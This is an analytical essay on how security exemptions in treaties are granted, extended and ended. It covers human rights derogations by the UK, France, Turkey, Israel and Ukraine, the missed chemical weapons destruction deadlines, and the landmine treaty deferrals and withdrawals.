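Peter Brannigan and Patrick McBride, whom police arrested the following month, told the European Court that the government was responding to a lost case rather than to an emergency. In *Brannigan and McBride* (1993), the judges upheld the derogation by 22 votes to 4. They found the emergency real and the government's response genuine, and gave weight to safeguards such as access to a lawyer after 48 hours. They also said a government must continually review whether it still needs its emergency measures. But in *Marshall* (2001) the Court rejected another challenge to the derogation, even though the UN committee had called the emergency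 provisions in Northern Ireland excessive and suggested that the UK consider withdrawing its Covenant derogation.

The UK withdrew its Convention derogation for Northern Ireland in February 2001, when the Terrorism Act 2000 took effect. The exemption from judicial control had lasted twelve years and ended three years after the Northern Ireland peace agreement. Police could still hold suspects for seven days, but only with a judge's approval after the first 48 hours. Seven-day detention was now part of permanent law, and Parliament later raised the maximum to 14 days and, between 2006 and 2011, to 28.

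### Detention without trial after 2001

The UK derogated again within a year, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the home secretary detain foreign nationals whom he suspected of international terrorism but could not deport, often because they risked torture at home. The government could hold them indefinitely unless they left for a country that would take them. Parliament had to renew the power regularly, and did so in 2003 and 2004.

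The detainees' challenge reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, which ruled by eight to one on 16 December 2004 that the detention power was incompatible with the Convention. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. But British citizens suspected of the same activities remained free, so the majority concluded that detaining only foreigners was discriminatory and could not be strictly necessary. Lord Hoffmann went further and denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation.

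The judges quashed the derogation order, but under British law they could only declare the detention statute incompatible with the Convention. The detainees therefore stayed in custody until Parliament acted. The government let the detention power expire in March 2005 and withdrew the derogation. In 2009 the European Court reached much the same conclusion as the Lords.

Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a person could meet. The home secretary could use them against British citizens as well as foreigners. The act that created them also allowed house arrest under a further derogation, but the government never used this power. In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with a milder system that continues today.

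The Lords' ruling led to the end of indefinite imprisonment on suspicion. But the government kept a way to restrict suspects without a criminal trial, and extended it to people the old power had not covered.

### France and Turkey: from emergency decree to ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 and notified the Council of Europe on 24 November. Prefects, the government's representatives in each area, could order home searches without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could put people under house arrest. The authorities carried out more than 4,000 searches and also used the emergency powers against people with no suspected link to the attackers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page lists a case about home curfews for people suspected of taking part in violence around a climate summit.

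Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017, along with the derogation. Two days earlier, President Macron had signed a counter-terrorism law that kept milder versions of several emergency powers. Prefects now needed a judge's approval to search a home. The minister could no longer confine suspects to their homes but could forbid them to leave their municipality, for up to twelve months in total. The authorities could still close places of worship and set up security zones.

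Legislators set these four powers to expire on 31 December 2020, then extended them by seven months. In July 2021, nearly four years after France told other governments that the emergency was over, legislators removed the time limit and made the powers permanent.

Turkey declared its emergency after the attempted coup of 15 July 2016 and derogated from the Convention within a week. The government ruled largely by decree, dismissing more than 100,000 public employees. At first, police could hold suspects for 30 days before a judge saw them. Parliament extended the three-month emergency seven times before it expired in July 2018.

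The European Court accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency, but did not accept everything the government did afterwards. In *Pişkin* (2020), it ruled that the derogation did not excuse Turkish courts from properly examining a dismissed employee's case. In *Kavala* (2019) and similar cases, it held that the derogation could not justify detaining people without strong evidence of guilt, because prosecutors had relied on an ordinary law that required such evidence and the emergency had not changed that law.

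A week after the emergency expired, the Turkish parliament passed Law 7145. For three years, the law let ministries continue to dismiss employees over alleged terrorist links and let police hold some suspects for up to 12 days with a judge's approval. Parliament later extended these powers. The law also gave provincial governors a new power, with no end date, to bar people from particular areas for up to 15 days.

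### Israel's derogation since 1991

Israel derogated from the Covenant when it joined on 3 October 1991. In its notice, reproduced by Human Rights Watch, Israel cited threats of war, armed attacks and terrorism, and a state of emergency in force since May 1948. The notice suspends Article 9, on liberty and detention, to the extent that Israel's security measures conflict with it. Israel has kept this derogation in place for 35 years.

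Within Israel, the emergency does have a time limit. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, usually extends it for a year at a time. In November 2026 it approved a shorter extension, to 18 March 2027, because the temporary committee formed after the October election could recommend only four months. According to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency* (2026), the vote was 8 to 1 in the 120-member parliament. The low turnout suggests that members regard renewal as routine.

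The emergency also keeps other laws in force, including a 1979 law that allows detention without trial on security grounds. The Knesset would have to replace or give up each of these laws before it could safely let the emergency lapse. Meanwhile, it has added newer temporary rules, including wartime regulations on detaining suspected terrorists. In July it extended these regulations until January 2027, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Чрезвычайные нормы содержания террористов под стражей продлены до января 2027 года* (2026).

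Israel faces serious and recurring attacks, including the Hamas attack of October 2023, so the emergency is real. The main objection is to how Israel has used the exemption. In a review summarised by Human Rights Watch (1998), the UN committee criticised Israel for detaining people without trial for long and apparently indefinite periods, some of them as "bargaining chips". The committee considered this incompatible with Articles 7 and 16 of the Covenant, which no state may suspend.

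Israel's derogation is a clear example of an exemption renewed without end. The Knesset regularly renews the domestic state of emergency for a limited period, but Israel's notice of derogation to the UN has no expiry date.

### Ukraine's wartime derogation

Ukraine has derogated since 2015, at first because of the war in its east. After Russia's full-scale invasion, it notified the Council of Europe of martial law across the country from 24 February 2022, for an initial 30 days (Council of Europe, 2022). Parliament has since extended martial law repeatedly, usually for 90 days. UNN's *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine* (2026) reports that 293 members voted on 26 October to continue it until 29 January 2027. It was the current parliament's 21st vote on the matter.

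In April 2024 Ukraine reduced the number of rights covered by its derogation. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2024) lists freedom of religion and the right to an effective remedy among those restored. But a Ukrainian notice from January 2025, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, again includes the right to an effective remedy, along with the rights to liberty, a fair trial and privacy.

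The same notice reports that in July 2024 Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down a wartime rule that had automatically extended a suspect's detention for up to two months if no court could hold a hearing. The ruling took effect three months later. A separate rule still extends detention for up to two months when a court cannot hold a preparatory hearing.

Ukraine's derogation counts as "renewed without end" because parliament has extended martial law many times and there is no credible end date. That classification is weaker evidence of an intent to keep the exemption permanently than it is for Israel, because Ukraine is fighting a full-scale invasion and has narrowed the exemption during the war. Its intentions will be easier to judge after the fighting stops.

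### Which governments derogate

Hafner-Burton and colleagues collected notices under the Covenant, the European Convention and the American Convention on Human Rights. They found 586 derogations by 33 states, in force during 232 country-years (one country-year is one country in one year). The number of notices is a poor measure of how long an emergency lasted. Peru alone filed 264, partly because its constitution limits each emergency declaration to 60 days.

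To study which governments choose to derogate, the researchers also had to identify those that could have, so they had assistants search the US State Department's human rights reports for emergencies, declared or not. Between 1977 and 2007, treaty members faced emergencies in 1,193 country-years and derogated in only about 20 percent of them.

The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how a country's institutions affected its odds of derogating. They counted a country as a stable democracy if it had scored at least 7 on Polity, a scale from −10 to 10, in that year and each of the previous five. Their full model also accounted for political violence, population, income and the time since the last derogation. In that model, the odds of derogating were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies as for other countries (coefficient 0.927), and about twice as high for countries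 whose courts can overrule the executive as for countries whose courts cannot (coefficient 0.683).

Hafner-Burton and colleagues use domestic politics to explain why democracies are more likely than autocracies to derogate from human rights treaties. A democratic government expects voters and judges to challenge emergency measures, so it derogates to assure them that the measures are necessary, legal and temporary. An autocrat whom nobody can hold to account has less reason to do so.

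If this explanation is right, democracies should avoid derogating year after year, because voters and judges would stop believing the assurance. But neither democracy nor strong courts consistently predicted how long derogations lasted. In countries with these institutions, derogations tended to end quickly when violence was low and persist when it was high. The researchers identified five states with both features that had derogated for at least five years in a row: Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the UK. They acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain these cases.

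The study is also limited because it records only whether judges have the power to overrule the executive, not whether they use it, and because its data predate the French emergency, Turkey's emergency after the coup attempt and the war in Ukraine. Later research has found different patterns. *Pandemic Pass?* reports that derogations from the Covenant during COVID-19 were not concentrated among democracies. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, which analyses statistics on the use of Article 15, argues that states misuse it for long, entrenched emergencies.

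### Do derogations contain emergencies or make them normal?

Defenders argue that derogation makes emergency powers visible. Citizens, courts and other governments can read in the notice what has changed, and object if officials go further. Without derogation, governments may use the same powers and notify no one. Between 1984 and 1988, the UK detained suspects without prompt access to a judge while telling other states that it was complying fully. Governments have never derogated for military operations abroad, according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, although soldiers on such missions have detained people.

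Critics reply that a derogation turns a breach of the treaty into lawful conduct, and that judges defer to governments on whether the emergency continues. Officials grow used to emergency powers, and other laws come to depend on them. Legislators may then compare a proposed permanent law with those powers rather than with the law before the emergency. The French law of 2017 looked moderate compared with the warrantless searches of the emergency, but it gave the authorities more power than they had before the attacks.

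Britain's experience after 2001 is the strongest evidence for the defenders, because a domestic court used the treaty's conditions to end the worst of the exemption in about three years. Ukraine's narrower list of suspended rights also supports them, though more tentatively. Israel's experience supports the critics. Northern Ireland supports both sides, because the UK had to defend its derogation repeatedly, but the Court accepted it each time and it lasted twelve years.

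France and Turkey ended their derogations after about two years, which appears to support the defenders' view. The table compares the powers that they and the UK used during each derogation with those they had afterwards.

| Emergency | During the derogation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Northern Ireland, 1988–2001 | Seven days' detention on a minister's authority | Seven days, with a judge's approval after 48 hours |
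| UK, 2001–2005 | Indefinite detention of foreign suspects | Curfews, tags and other restrictions, also for British citizens |
| France, 2015–2017 | Searches without a warrant; house arrest | Searches with a judge's approval; confinement to a municipality |
| Turkey, 2016–2018 | Mass dismissals by decree; at first, 30 days in police custody | Dismissals by ministries; up to 12 days in custody with a judge's approval |

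In each case, the government lost some freedom, usually because judges gained more control or the maximum period became shorter. But each government kept some of the powers it had gained in the emergency, so these exemptions were at least partly replaced. Many effects of the emergency also outlasted it. For example, a Turkish teacher whom the government dismissed in 2016 did not get the job back when the derogation ended.

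The end of a notice therefore shows only that the government no longer relies on the treaty's emergency clause. The government may believe, rightly or wrongly, that its remaining powers comply with the treaty, as the UK did in 1984. The date can also mislead, because a government may report the end of an emergency late. Moldova's emergency ended on 30 December 2023, but Moldova did not tell the Council of Europe until 11 April 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*.

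Once a government moves emergency powers into ordinary law, it no longer has to send notices about them under the derogation clause. For example, Article 15 did not require France to notify other states in 2021 when it removed the time limit on its counter-terrorism powers. People can still challenge such laws in court.

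## Chemical weapons: stockpiles kept past the destruction deadline

A derogation can last for as long as a government can argue that its emergency continues. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, set a deadline for members to destroy their chemical weapons and limited how far it could be extended. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline, the United States by more than eleven years, but both finished destroying their stockpiles.

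The convention, overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, took effect on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. Under Article I, reproduced in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a member may never make, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any it has. No country could destroy thousands of tonnes of nerve agent on the day it joined, so the treaty let members keep declared weapons while destroying them. OPCW inspectors monitor both the storage and the destruction.

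This permission only partly fits the definition of a security exemption, because it gave states time to comply but no freedom to use the weapons or prepare to use them. The treaty's technical rules, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, barred holders from moving weapons out of storage except for destruction, and from replacing the chemicals or the shells. Security did influence the timetable, though. Under the annex, the order of destruction takes account of members' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period" and follows a principle of "levelling out" the stockpiles. Until they finished destroying their stockpiles, the holders also had weapons that every other member was forbidden to acquire.

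### The timetable and the extensions

Members had to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten, by 29 April 2007. A state that could not finish in time could ask the other members for an extension. Any extension had to be "the minimum necessary" and could not run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the treaty took effect.

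| State | Declared stock | Final deadline, with any extension | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 tonnes | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 tonnes | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | About 2,000 tonnes | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | About 1,400 tonnes, mostly less dangerous chemicals | April 2012 | November 2017 |
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes | April 2012 | September 2017 |
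| United States | About 28,000 tonnes | April 2012 | July 2023 |

Iraq and Syria joined later, under separate arrangements. Albania was the first country to finish destroying its stockpile and also the first to miss its deadline, by about ten weeks. *Train Wreck* (Koplow 2013), a legal study of the American delay, reports that Albania never asked for an extension and that the OPCW made no formal response.

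The United States met the first two targets early, then obtained three more years to reach 45 percent. Russia did not reach 1 percent until April 2003, three years late. In December 2006 the members gave both countries until April 2012 to finish, the longest extension the treaty allowed. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) points out that the United States had already stated in its request that it did not expect to meet that date. The members therefore knew when they granted the extension that it would probably not be long enough.

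### Why the two largest holders were late

When Congress ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, officials expected to finish in 1994 at a cost of $1.7 billion. By 2012 they expected to finish in 2023, and the cost estimate had passed $38 billion. The work was difficult because many of the weapons were corroded or leaking, most also contained explosives, and workers had to take them apart in sealed plants of a kind nobody had built before. Koplow also describes slow environmental permits, accidents that stopped work for months, and years of poor management.

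Two decisions by Congress added to the delay. The weapons were stored at nine sites, and the army had considered building only three incinerators on the US mainland. But people did not want nerve agent travelling past their homes, and in 1994 Congress prohibited moving the weapons across state lines, so each site needed its own plant. Residents near some sites also opposed incineration because they feared the smokestack emissions. Congress required other methods at Pueblo, Colorado, and Lexington, Kentucky, although no one had shown that these methods worked on the necessary scale.

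Pueblo and Lexington held only about a tenth of the original stockpile, but they accounted for the entire American overrun after January 2012, when the last of the other sites finished. In 2010 the Pentagon concluded that sending the remaining weapons to existing incinerators was the only option with a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017. The law prohibited this, and Congress did not change it. The United States was late partly because the task was hard and partly because Congress put local objections ahead of the treaty deadline.

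The treaty gave the United States some support for this choice, because it required members to give the "highest priority" to protecting people and the environment and to follow their own national safety standards. The United States could argue that a country that met these requirements had not broken the treaty by finishing late. Asada doubts that the safety clause could override the deadline, and notes that the United States did not explicitly rely on it when members debated the problem in 2011.

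Russia's main problem was that it could not pay for destruction plants after the Soviet economy collapsed, and it destroyed nothing under the treaty until December 2002. Western governments helped, with about $1 billion from the United States and $475 million from Germany, but they and Russia argued over secrecy, legal liability and who should pay for what. Russia rejected incineration as "primitive" and built seven plants that mostly neutralised the agents chemically.

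By the April 2012 deadline, the United States and Russia had each destroyed just under 25,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. This was 90 percent of the American stockpile but only 62 percent of the Russian one.

### The 2011 decision

By 2011 the members could not lawfully grant any more time. A formal amendment to the treaty fails if a single member votes against it. Under the treaty's enforcement article, members can suspend a state's rights or, in grave cases, refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia both have a veto. The treaty has no procedure for a state that cooperates with inspectors but falls behind schedule. Asada, who took part in the final stage of the negotiations, recalls no discussion of such a procedure and suggests that the negotiators may have thought the extension rules were enough.

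After two years of consultations, the members adopted a decision on 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline. The text, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), applied to the United States, Russia and Libya, where civil war and UN sanctions had interrupted the work. If they missed the date, they had to:

- destroy the remaining weapons "in the shortest time possible", at their own expense and under inspection
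- submit a detailed plan with a planned completion date
- report their progress at every regular session of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council and every annual conference of the members
- invite OPCW delegations to visit the destruction plants and meet officials.

The OPCW's director-general had to report separately, using the inspectors' own information.

The decision avoided a finding of breach. The members adopted it before any state had missed the deadline, and its requirements applied only if one did. They relied on their general power to oversee the treaty instead of the enforcement article. The text describes an "inability to fully meet" the deadline, for reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states, and never calls it a violation. But it also states that further extensions "are not possible". The members therefore put the overdue stocks under closer supervision without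 making them lawful or declaring them unlawful.

The OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) records 101 votes for the decision and one against, by Iran. The Executive Council had approved it by 39 to 1, with Iran also opposed. Iran wanted the members to recognise non-compliance and report it to the United Nations, set a very short deadline for the remaining weapons, and hold a special conference to review progress. Iraq had attacked Iranians with chemical weapons in the 1980s, and Iran's ambassador said that even one remaining chemical bomb endangered peace. He also argued that the United States could finish on time with enough money and determination. Koplow observes that the ambassador's statements on non-compliance focused on the United States and did not mention Russia or Libya.

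Iran had the better legal argument. Koplow, who is American, also concludes that the United States violated the treaty, because it still had chemical weapons after the deadline of 29 April 2012. He considers this a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and thinks the United States should have admitted it openly. According to CBW Events, which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, most governments attributed the overruns to technical and economic problems rather than unwillingness to disarm.

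A finding of breach would probably not have sped up the American work, because the two remaining plants were still under construction. Iran's complaint that the decision was open-ended is more persuasive. The Executive Council denied this because each state had to name a date, but the three states chose their own dates and faced no stated penalty for missing them. Russia finished 21 months after its chosen date of December 2015, while the United States finished two months before its date of September 2023.

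### Why the overrun ended

Chemical weapons stockpiles are the clearest example of an exemption that ran past its deadline and then ended. Russia destroyed its last declared chemical weapons on 27 September 2017, almost five and a half years late. The United States destroyed its last, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023, a little over eleven years late.

The most important reason is probably that the American armed forces had little use for the weapons. Except for a small batch in the late 1980s, the United States had made none since 1969. By the early 1980s the Pentagon considered 90 percent of the stockpile obsolete. According to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, President George H. W. Bush announced in May 1991 that the United States would give up chemical weapons, even for retaliation, once the treaty took effect. The old weapons were also dangerous to keep, with more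 than 5,000 recorded leaks since 1980. The residents who delayed the destruction objected to incinerators, but they did not want to keep nerve agent in their towns either.

American law and funding kept the programme going after the treaty deadline. Congress set its own final date of 31 December 2017, which the army also missed, and required regular reports. When the estimated cost of the last two plants rose from $7.9 billion to $10.6 billion, a law on overspending required the Pentagon to justify the programme or cancel it. In June 2011 the Pentagon certified that the work was essential to national security, partly because the treaty required it. The obligation thus helped protect the budget even though it was already clear that the United States would miss the treaty deadline.

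The task also had a measurable end, unlike the research that justifies keeping the smallpox virus. Inspectors could count the tonnes that remained, and a destroyed shell could not return to the stockpile. Inspection made the American commitment believable, but it could not speed up the work. From January 2012 the United States had no destruction plant in operation and did not expect to open one until 2015, so for three years other governments could judge its sincerity only by its spending and construction work.

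Russia's motives are less clear. The Soviet army had built chemical weapons into its plans and training more fully than the American army had, so Russia may have given up more. But its stockpile was ageing, and foreign governments were helping pay to destroy it.

### Undeclared Russian agents

The inspectors confirmed only that Russia had destroyed what it declared. In the 1990s the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov and other insiders alleged that Soviet and then Russian laboratories had secretly developed new nerve agents, which became known as Novichok, that were more lethal than the old ones and designed to defeat Western detectors and protective equipment.

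In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, someone in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and in 2020 they found a related agent in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Britain and its allies blamed both attacks on the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

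Article II of the treaty defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists, so Russia could not defend such agents on the grounds that they were unlisted. Members later added Novichok agents to the list of the most dangerous chemicals, effective 7 June 2020, which brought them under the strictest rules on declaration and inspection.

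The permission to keep chemical weapons during destruction covered only declared stockpiles, so a hidden Novichok programme would be a separate violation of the ban. The exemption for Russia's 40,000 declared tonnes has ended. Russia is now supposed to follow the ban, but the Novichok poisonings are strong evidence that it does not.

They also show a weakness in the explanation for why the overrun ended. Inspection works well on weapons a government has declared and much less well on those it hides. Libya joined the treaty in 2004, but Muammar Gaddafi concealed several hundred mustard-gas munitions, which came to light only when the new government reported them after his fall in 2011. An army may also be glad to get rid of thousands of tonnes of leaking shells while an intelligence service keeps a few grams of poison for assassinations, too little to noticeably affect a measure of progress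 based on tonnes destroyed.

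## Landmines: a nine-year deferral granted and another refused

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, often long after the soldiers who laid it have left. The Red Cross estimated that these mines killed or maimed about 26,000 people a year in the late 1990s. Governments adopted two treaties on the mines, in May 1996 and September 1997. The first let any member put off some technical requirements for up to nine years. In the talks on the second, the United States asked to keep using the mines for nine years, was refused, and did not join.

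The deferral in the first treaty closely matches a time-limited security exemption. It had a fixed end date and, unlike the extensions for chemical weapons, let armies keep using the weapon until then.

### The deferral in the 1996 protocol

The first treaty is the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol restricts antipersonnel mines but does not ban them. Its technical annex, reproduced in GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, has two main requirements. A mine must give an ordinary detector a signal as strong as that from 8 grams of iron, so that people clearing a field can find it. Mines scattered from a distance, or laid by hand outside marked areas, must also stop working on their own. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a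 back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

A state that could not comply at once could defer either requirement for mines it had already made. Meanwhile, it had to minimise its use of those mines "to the extent feasible".

States could declare a deferral only when they joined, so they could not renew it. The same was true of the seven-year war crimes opt-out. The nine years ran from the day the protocol took effect, 3 December 1998, so every deferral ended on 3 December 2007. States that joined later got less time. Russia, which joined in March 2005, had less than three years.

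Six states declared deferrals, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Hungary announced that it would not use the option.

| State | Requirement deferred | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Self-destruction | Said in November 2007 that it no longer used such mines |
| China | Both | Said in November 2007 that it would comply on time; was still destroying non-compliant mines a year later |
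| Latvia | Detectability | Ended its deferral in July 2007, over four months early |
| Pakistan | Both | Said it had met the detectability deadline, without details |
| Russia | Both | Did not say in November 2007 whether it would comply; destroyed over 464,000 non-compliant mines in 2010 |
| Ukraine | Self-destruction | Did not say in November 2007 whether it would comply |

Belarus, Latvia and Ukraine had by then joined the second treaty, which banned their antipersonnel mines altogether. The deferral mattered most for China, Pakistan and Russia, but there is little evidence on those three countries. The protocol provides for annual reports and consultations but not for inspectors. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010), from a conference four weeks before the deadline, notes that only 46 of the 88 members had submitted that year's report.

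At that conference, Peter Herby of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked the deferring states to confirm that their deferrals were about to expire. Goose (2007), in *Statement on the Mine Ban Treaty, CCW Ninth Annual Conference*, complained that only Pakistan had clearly claimed to have made the changes, and in only one sentence. China then gave a firmer assurance. A year later, Hiznay (2008), in *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties*, said that the deadline had passed with "no inquiries from other States Parties". Goose and Hiznay both spoke for Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for a total ban.

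Stockpiles of old mines do not prove a breach, because the protocol restricts use and the annex allows an army to attach a piece of metal to an old mine just before laying it. China could therefore have been complying in November 2008, when Cheng (2008) reported in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Cheng Jingye, Head of the Chinese Delegation* that its forces were still destroying mines that failed the requirements. The same applies to the Russian mines destroyed in 2010, which are recorded in *Russian Federation* by Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the campaign against mines.

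Pakistan's case shows how little outsiders could check. The country reported destroying 43,248 mines between 2000 and 2009, less than 1 percent of a stockpile that Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2013) puts at six million or more. Pakistan may have modified the rest, planned to add metal when needed, or done neither.

All six deferrals legally expired, and no state asked for more time. However, nobody has shown that the three largest beneficiaries changed their behaviour on the day their exemptions ended. By contrast, the United States and Russia openly missed their deadline for destroying chemical weapons, while inspectors counted what remained.

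### What the United States asked for at Oslo

Campaigners and many governments thought the 1996 protocol was far too weak. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back before the end of 1997 and sign a complete ban. Delegates from about 90 countries negotiated the resulting Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997.

The United States announced only two weeks before the Oslo conference that it would take part. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), the United States wanted, at minimum, the right to keep mines in Korea, keep an anti-tank system that included antipersonnel mines, and leave the treaty if attacked, or some combination with the same effect during a long deferral.

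The length of the delay depended on when the nine years began. In *Clinton Spurns Global Ban On Land Mines*, Cloud describes a proposal to start them at ratification. The treaty separately gave members ten years to clear mines already in the ground, so he calculated that full compliance could have taken 19 years. Under a later compromise, reported by The Independent, any country could have deferred the ban on laying new mines until December 2006, nine years after signature. Negotiators had been discussing a two-year deferral.

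President Clinton set out the security case on 17 September, in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). The United States had 37,000 troops in South Korea, facing a North Korean army of a million, and Seoul was only 27 miles from the border. Minefields would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. The mines were in marked areas with no villages, so Clinton argued that they were not causing the humanitarian problem.

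He also defended American mines that destroy themselves. He said the military had tested thousands and all had worked on time except one, which was an hour late. His third point concerned anti-tank mines. The treaty permitted those with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, but it banned the antipersonnel mines that American forces scattered nearby to protect theirs.

The Korean argument was the most persuasive of these, because the minefields were fenced and few civilians could reach them. The complaint about anti-tank mines was weaker. One negotiator told Velin that relabelling separate antipersonnel mines as devices that explode when someone disturbs an anti-tank mine was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Such a device endangers whoever touches the anti-tank mine, while a separate antipersonnel mine endangers anyone who walks past.

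### Why the other delegations refused

Many delegations believed the treaty would lose its force if it contained any exception. Its first article commits members "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall that another state proposed a "temporary arrangement" for using mines in exceptional circumstances of national security, and that the others firmly rejected it. Both writers were in Oslo for the ICRC, which supported a ban. An exception for Korea would also have been politically hard to confine to Korea, since other governments had tense borders too.

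The most heavily mined countries were among the least willing to compromise. African states, including Angola and Mozambique, made up about a third of the participants and insisted on an immediate ban. Delegates also doubted that a concession would achieve much because, according to Velin, they expected China and Russia to stay out whatever the text allowed. Weakening it would therefore have brought in one major power at most.

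The voting rules probably mattered as much as these arguments. Negotiators had agreed the 1996 protocol by consensus, so any country that made or used mines could have blocked it, and a nine-year deferral was a small concession for including China, Russia and Pakistan. At Oslo a two-thirds majority could decide, and only governments that had already endorsed a ban could take part as full members. The African group alone could prevent a two-thirds majority for the American amendments, and the United States' only leverage was refusing to sign.

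Delegates were willing to accept some delay. Maslen and Herby report that they considered a general transition period that any state could use, but dropped it when the United States said it was not enough. The final treaty gives members four years to destroy their stockpiles, up from one year in the first draft. Members have ten years to clear mined land, and a majority of them can extend that period for up to ten years at a time. These periods give governments time to comply, but do not allow armies to lay new mines.

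### American policy since 1997

Clinton announced that he would not sign the treaty and set his own timetable in the same speech. The United States would stop using all antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and aim to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. In 1998 he promised to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable replacements.

President George W. Bush abandoned that goal in 2004. His policy ended the use of mines without self-destruct mechanisms after 2010 but allowed self-destructing mines indefinitely, in Korea and elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that defended the policy, cites tests of about 67,000 self-destructing mines as evidence that they are reliable.

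Later presidents repeatedly reversed each other's policies. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped buying antipersonnel mines and limited their use to the Korean peninsula. The first Trump administration lifted that limit in January 2020, and President Biden restored it in June 2022. In November 2024 Biden nevertheless agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rescinded Biden's policy.

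The United States had asked other governments for a nine-year deferral, then allowed itself far longer. Even Obama and Biden, who accepted the tightest limits, kept the exception for Korea that Clinton had hoped to end by 2006. A nine-year exemption in the treaty would probably have expired before the Pentagon was ready, and the United States would have had to seek an extension, violate the treaty or withdraw from it.

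Joining the landmine treaty might have changed what the United States did. A treaty deadline helped to protect the budget for destroying American chemical weapons, whereas Clinton's landmine deadlines were not treaty obligations, and his successor could cancel them on his own. To join, however, the United States would have needed the Senate to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote, in addition to signing it.

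### What the refusal gained and cost

The treaty gained support quickly without an exemption. Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) reports 122 signatories in December 1997 and 162 members twenty years later. Landmine Monitor (2008) found that governments now rarely used antipersonnel mines, and it confirmed use since May 2007 only by the armed forces of Myanmar and Russia.

The ban also seems to have influenced countries that never joined. American forces laid almost no antipersonnel mines between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024. China told researchers in 2014 that the mines no longer had a prominent role in its defence planning, according to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2022). Changes in tactics or the absence of a major land war may explain some of this restraint. The 1996 protocol also set limits, though Goose argues that it made mines more respectable, because India, Pakistan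 and South Korea began producing new ones that met its requirements.

The drawback was that the largest military powers stayed outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2007) estimated that 36 non-members held more than 160 million antipersonnel mines, nearly all of them in China, Russia, the United States, Pakistan and India. That total was probably much too high, because it included 110 million for China, which said in 2014 that it had about five million. With China's own figure, the 2007 total would be roughly 55 million.

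The refusal at Oslo can reasonably account for only the American share of that cost. China, India and Russia did not negotiate as full participants, and Pakistan did not attend. Russia's absence later did the most damage, because its army has laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine since 2022, and its neighbours had given up mines.

### Five withdrawals and a suspension

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and in April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that the military threat had grown and that their armies needed every available means of defence. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The treaty's members ended their December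 2025 meeting by expressing regret, according to an Anadolu report republished by Transcend.

Finland and Poland had been hesitant from the beginning. Finland attended the Oslo conference only as an observer and asked for much more time to destroy its stockpile. Poland signed in 1997 but, as Landmine Monitor (2007) reports, later backed away from early ratification. Neither country joined until 2012.

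Withdrawal gave these governments what an exemption would have, and on easier terms. Article 20 requires a full explanation and six months' notice, but no other member has to agree. A withdrawal also does not expire, so the government never has to justify it again. But it is more visible than an exemption and ends all of the state's duties under the treaty, including clearing land and helping victims.

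Ukraine could not use this route. Under Article 20, if a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Some negotiators had wanted to prohibit withdrawal altogether, because governments would be most tempted to leave during a war, when the ban mattered most.

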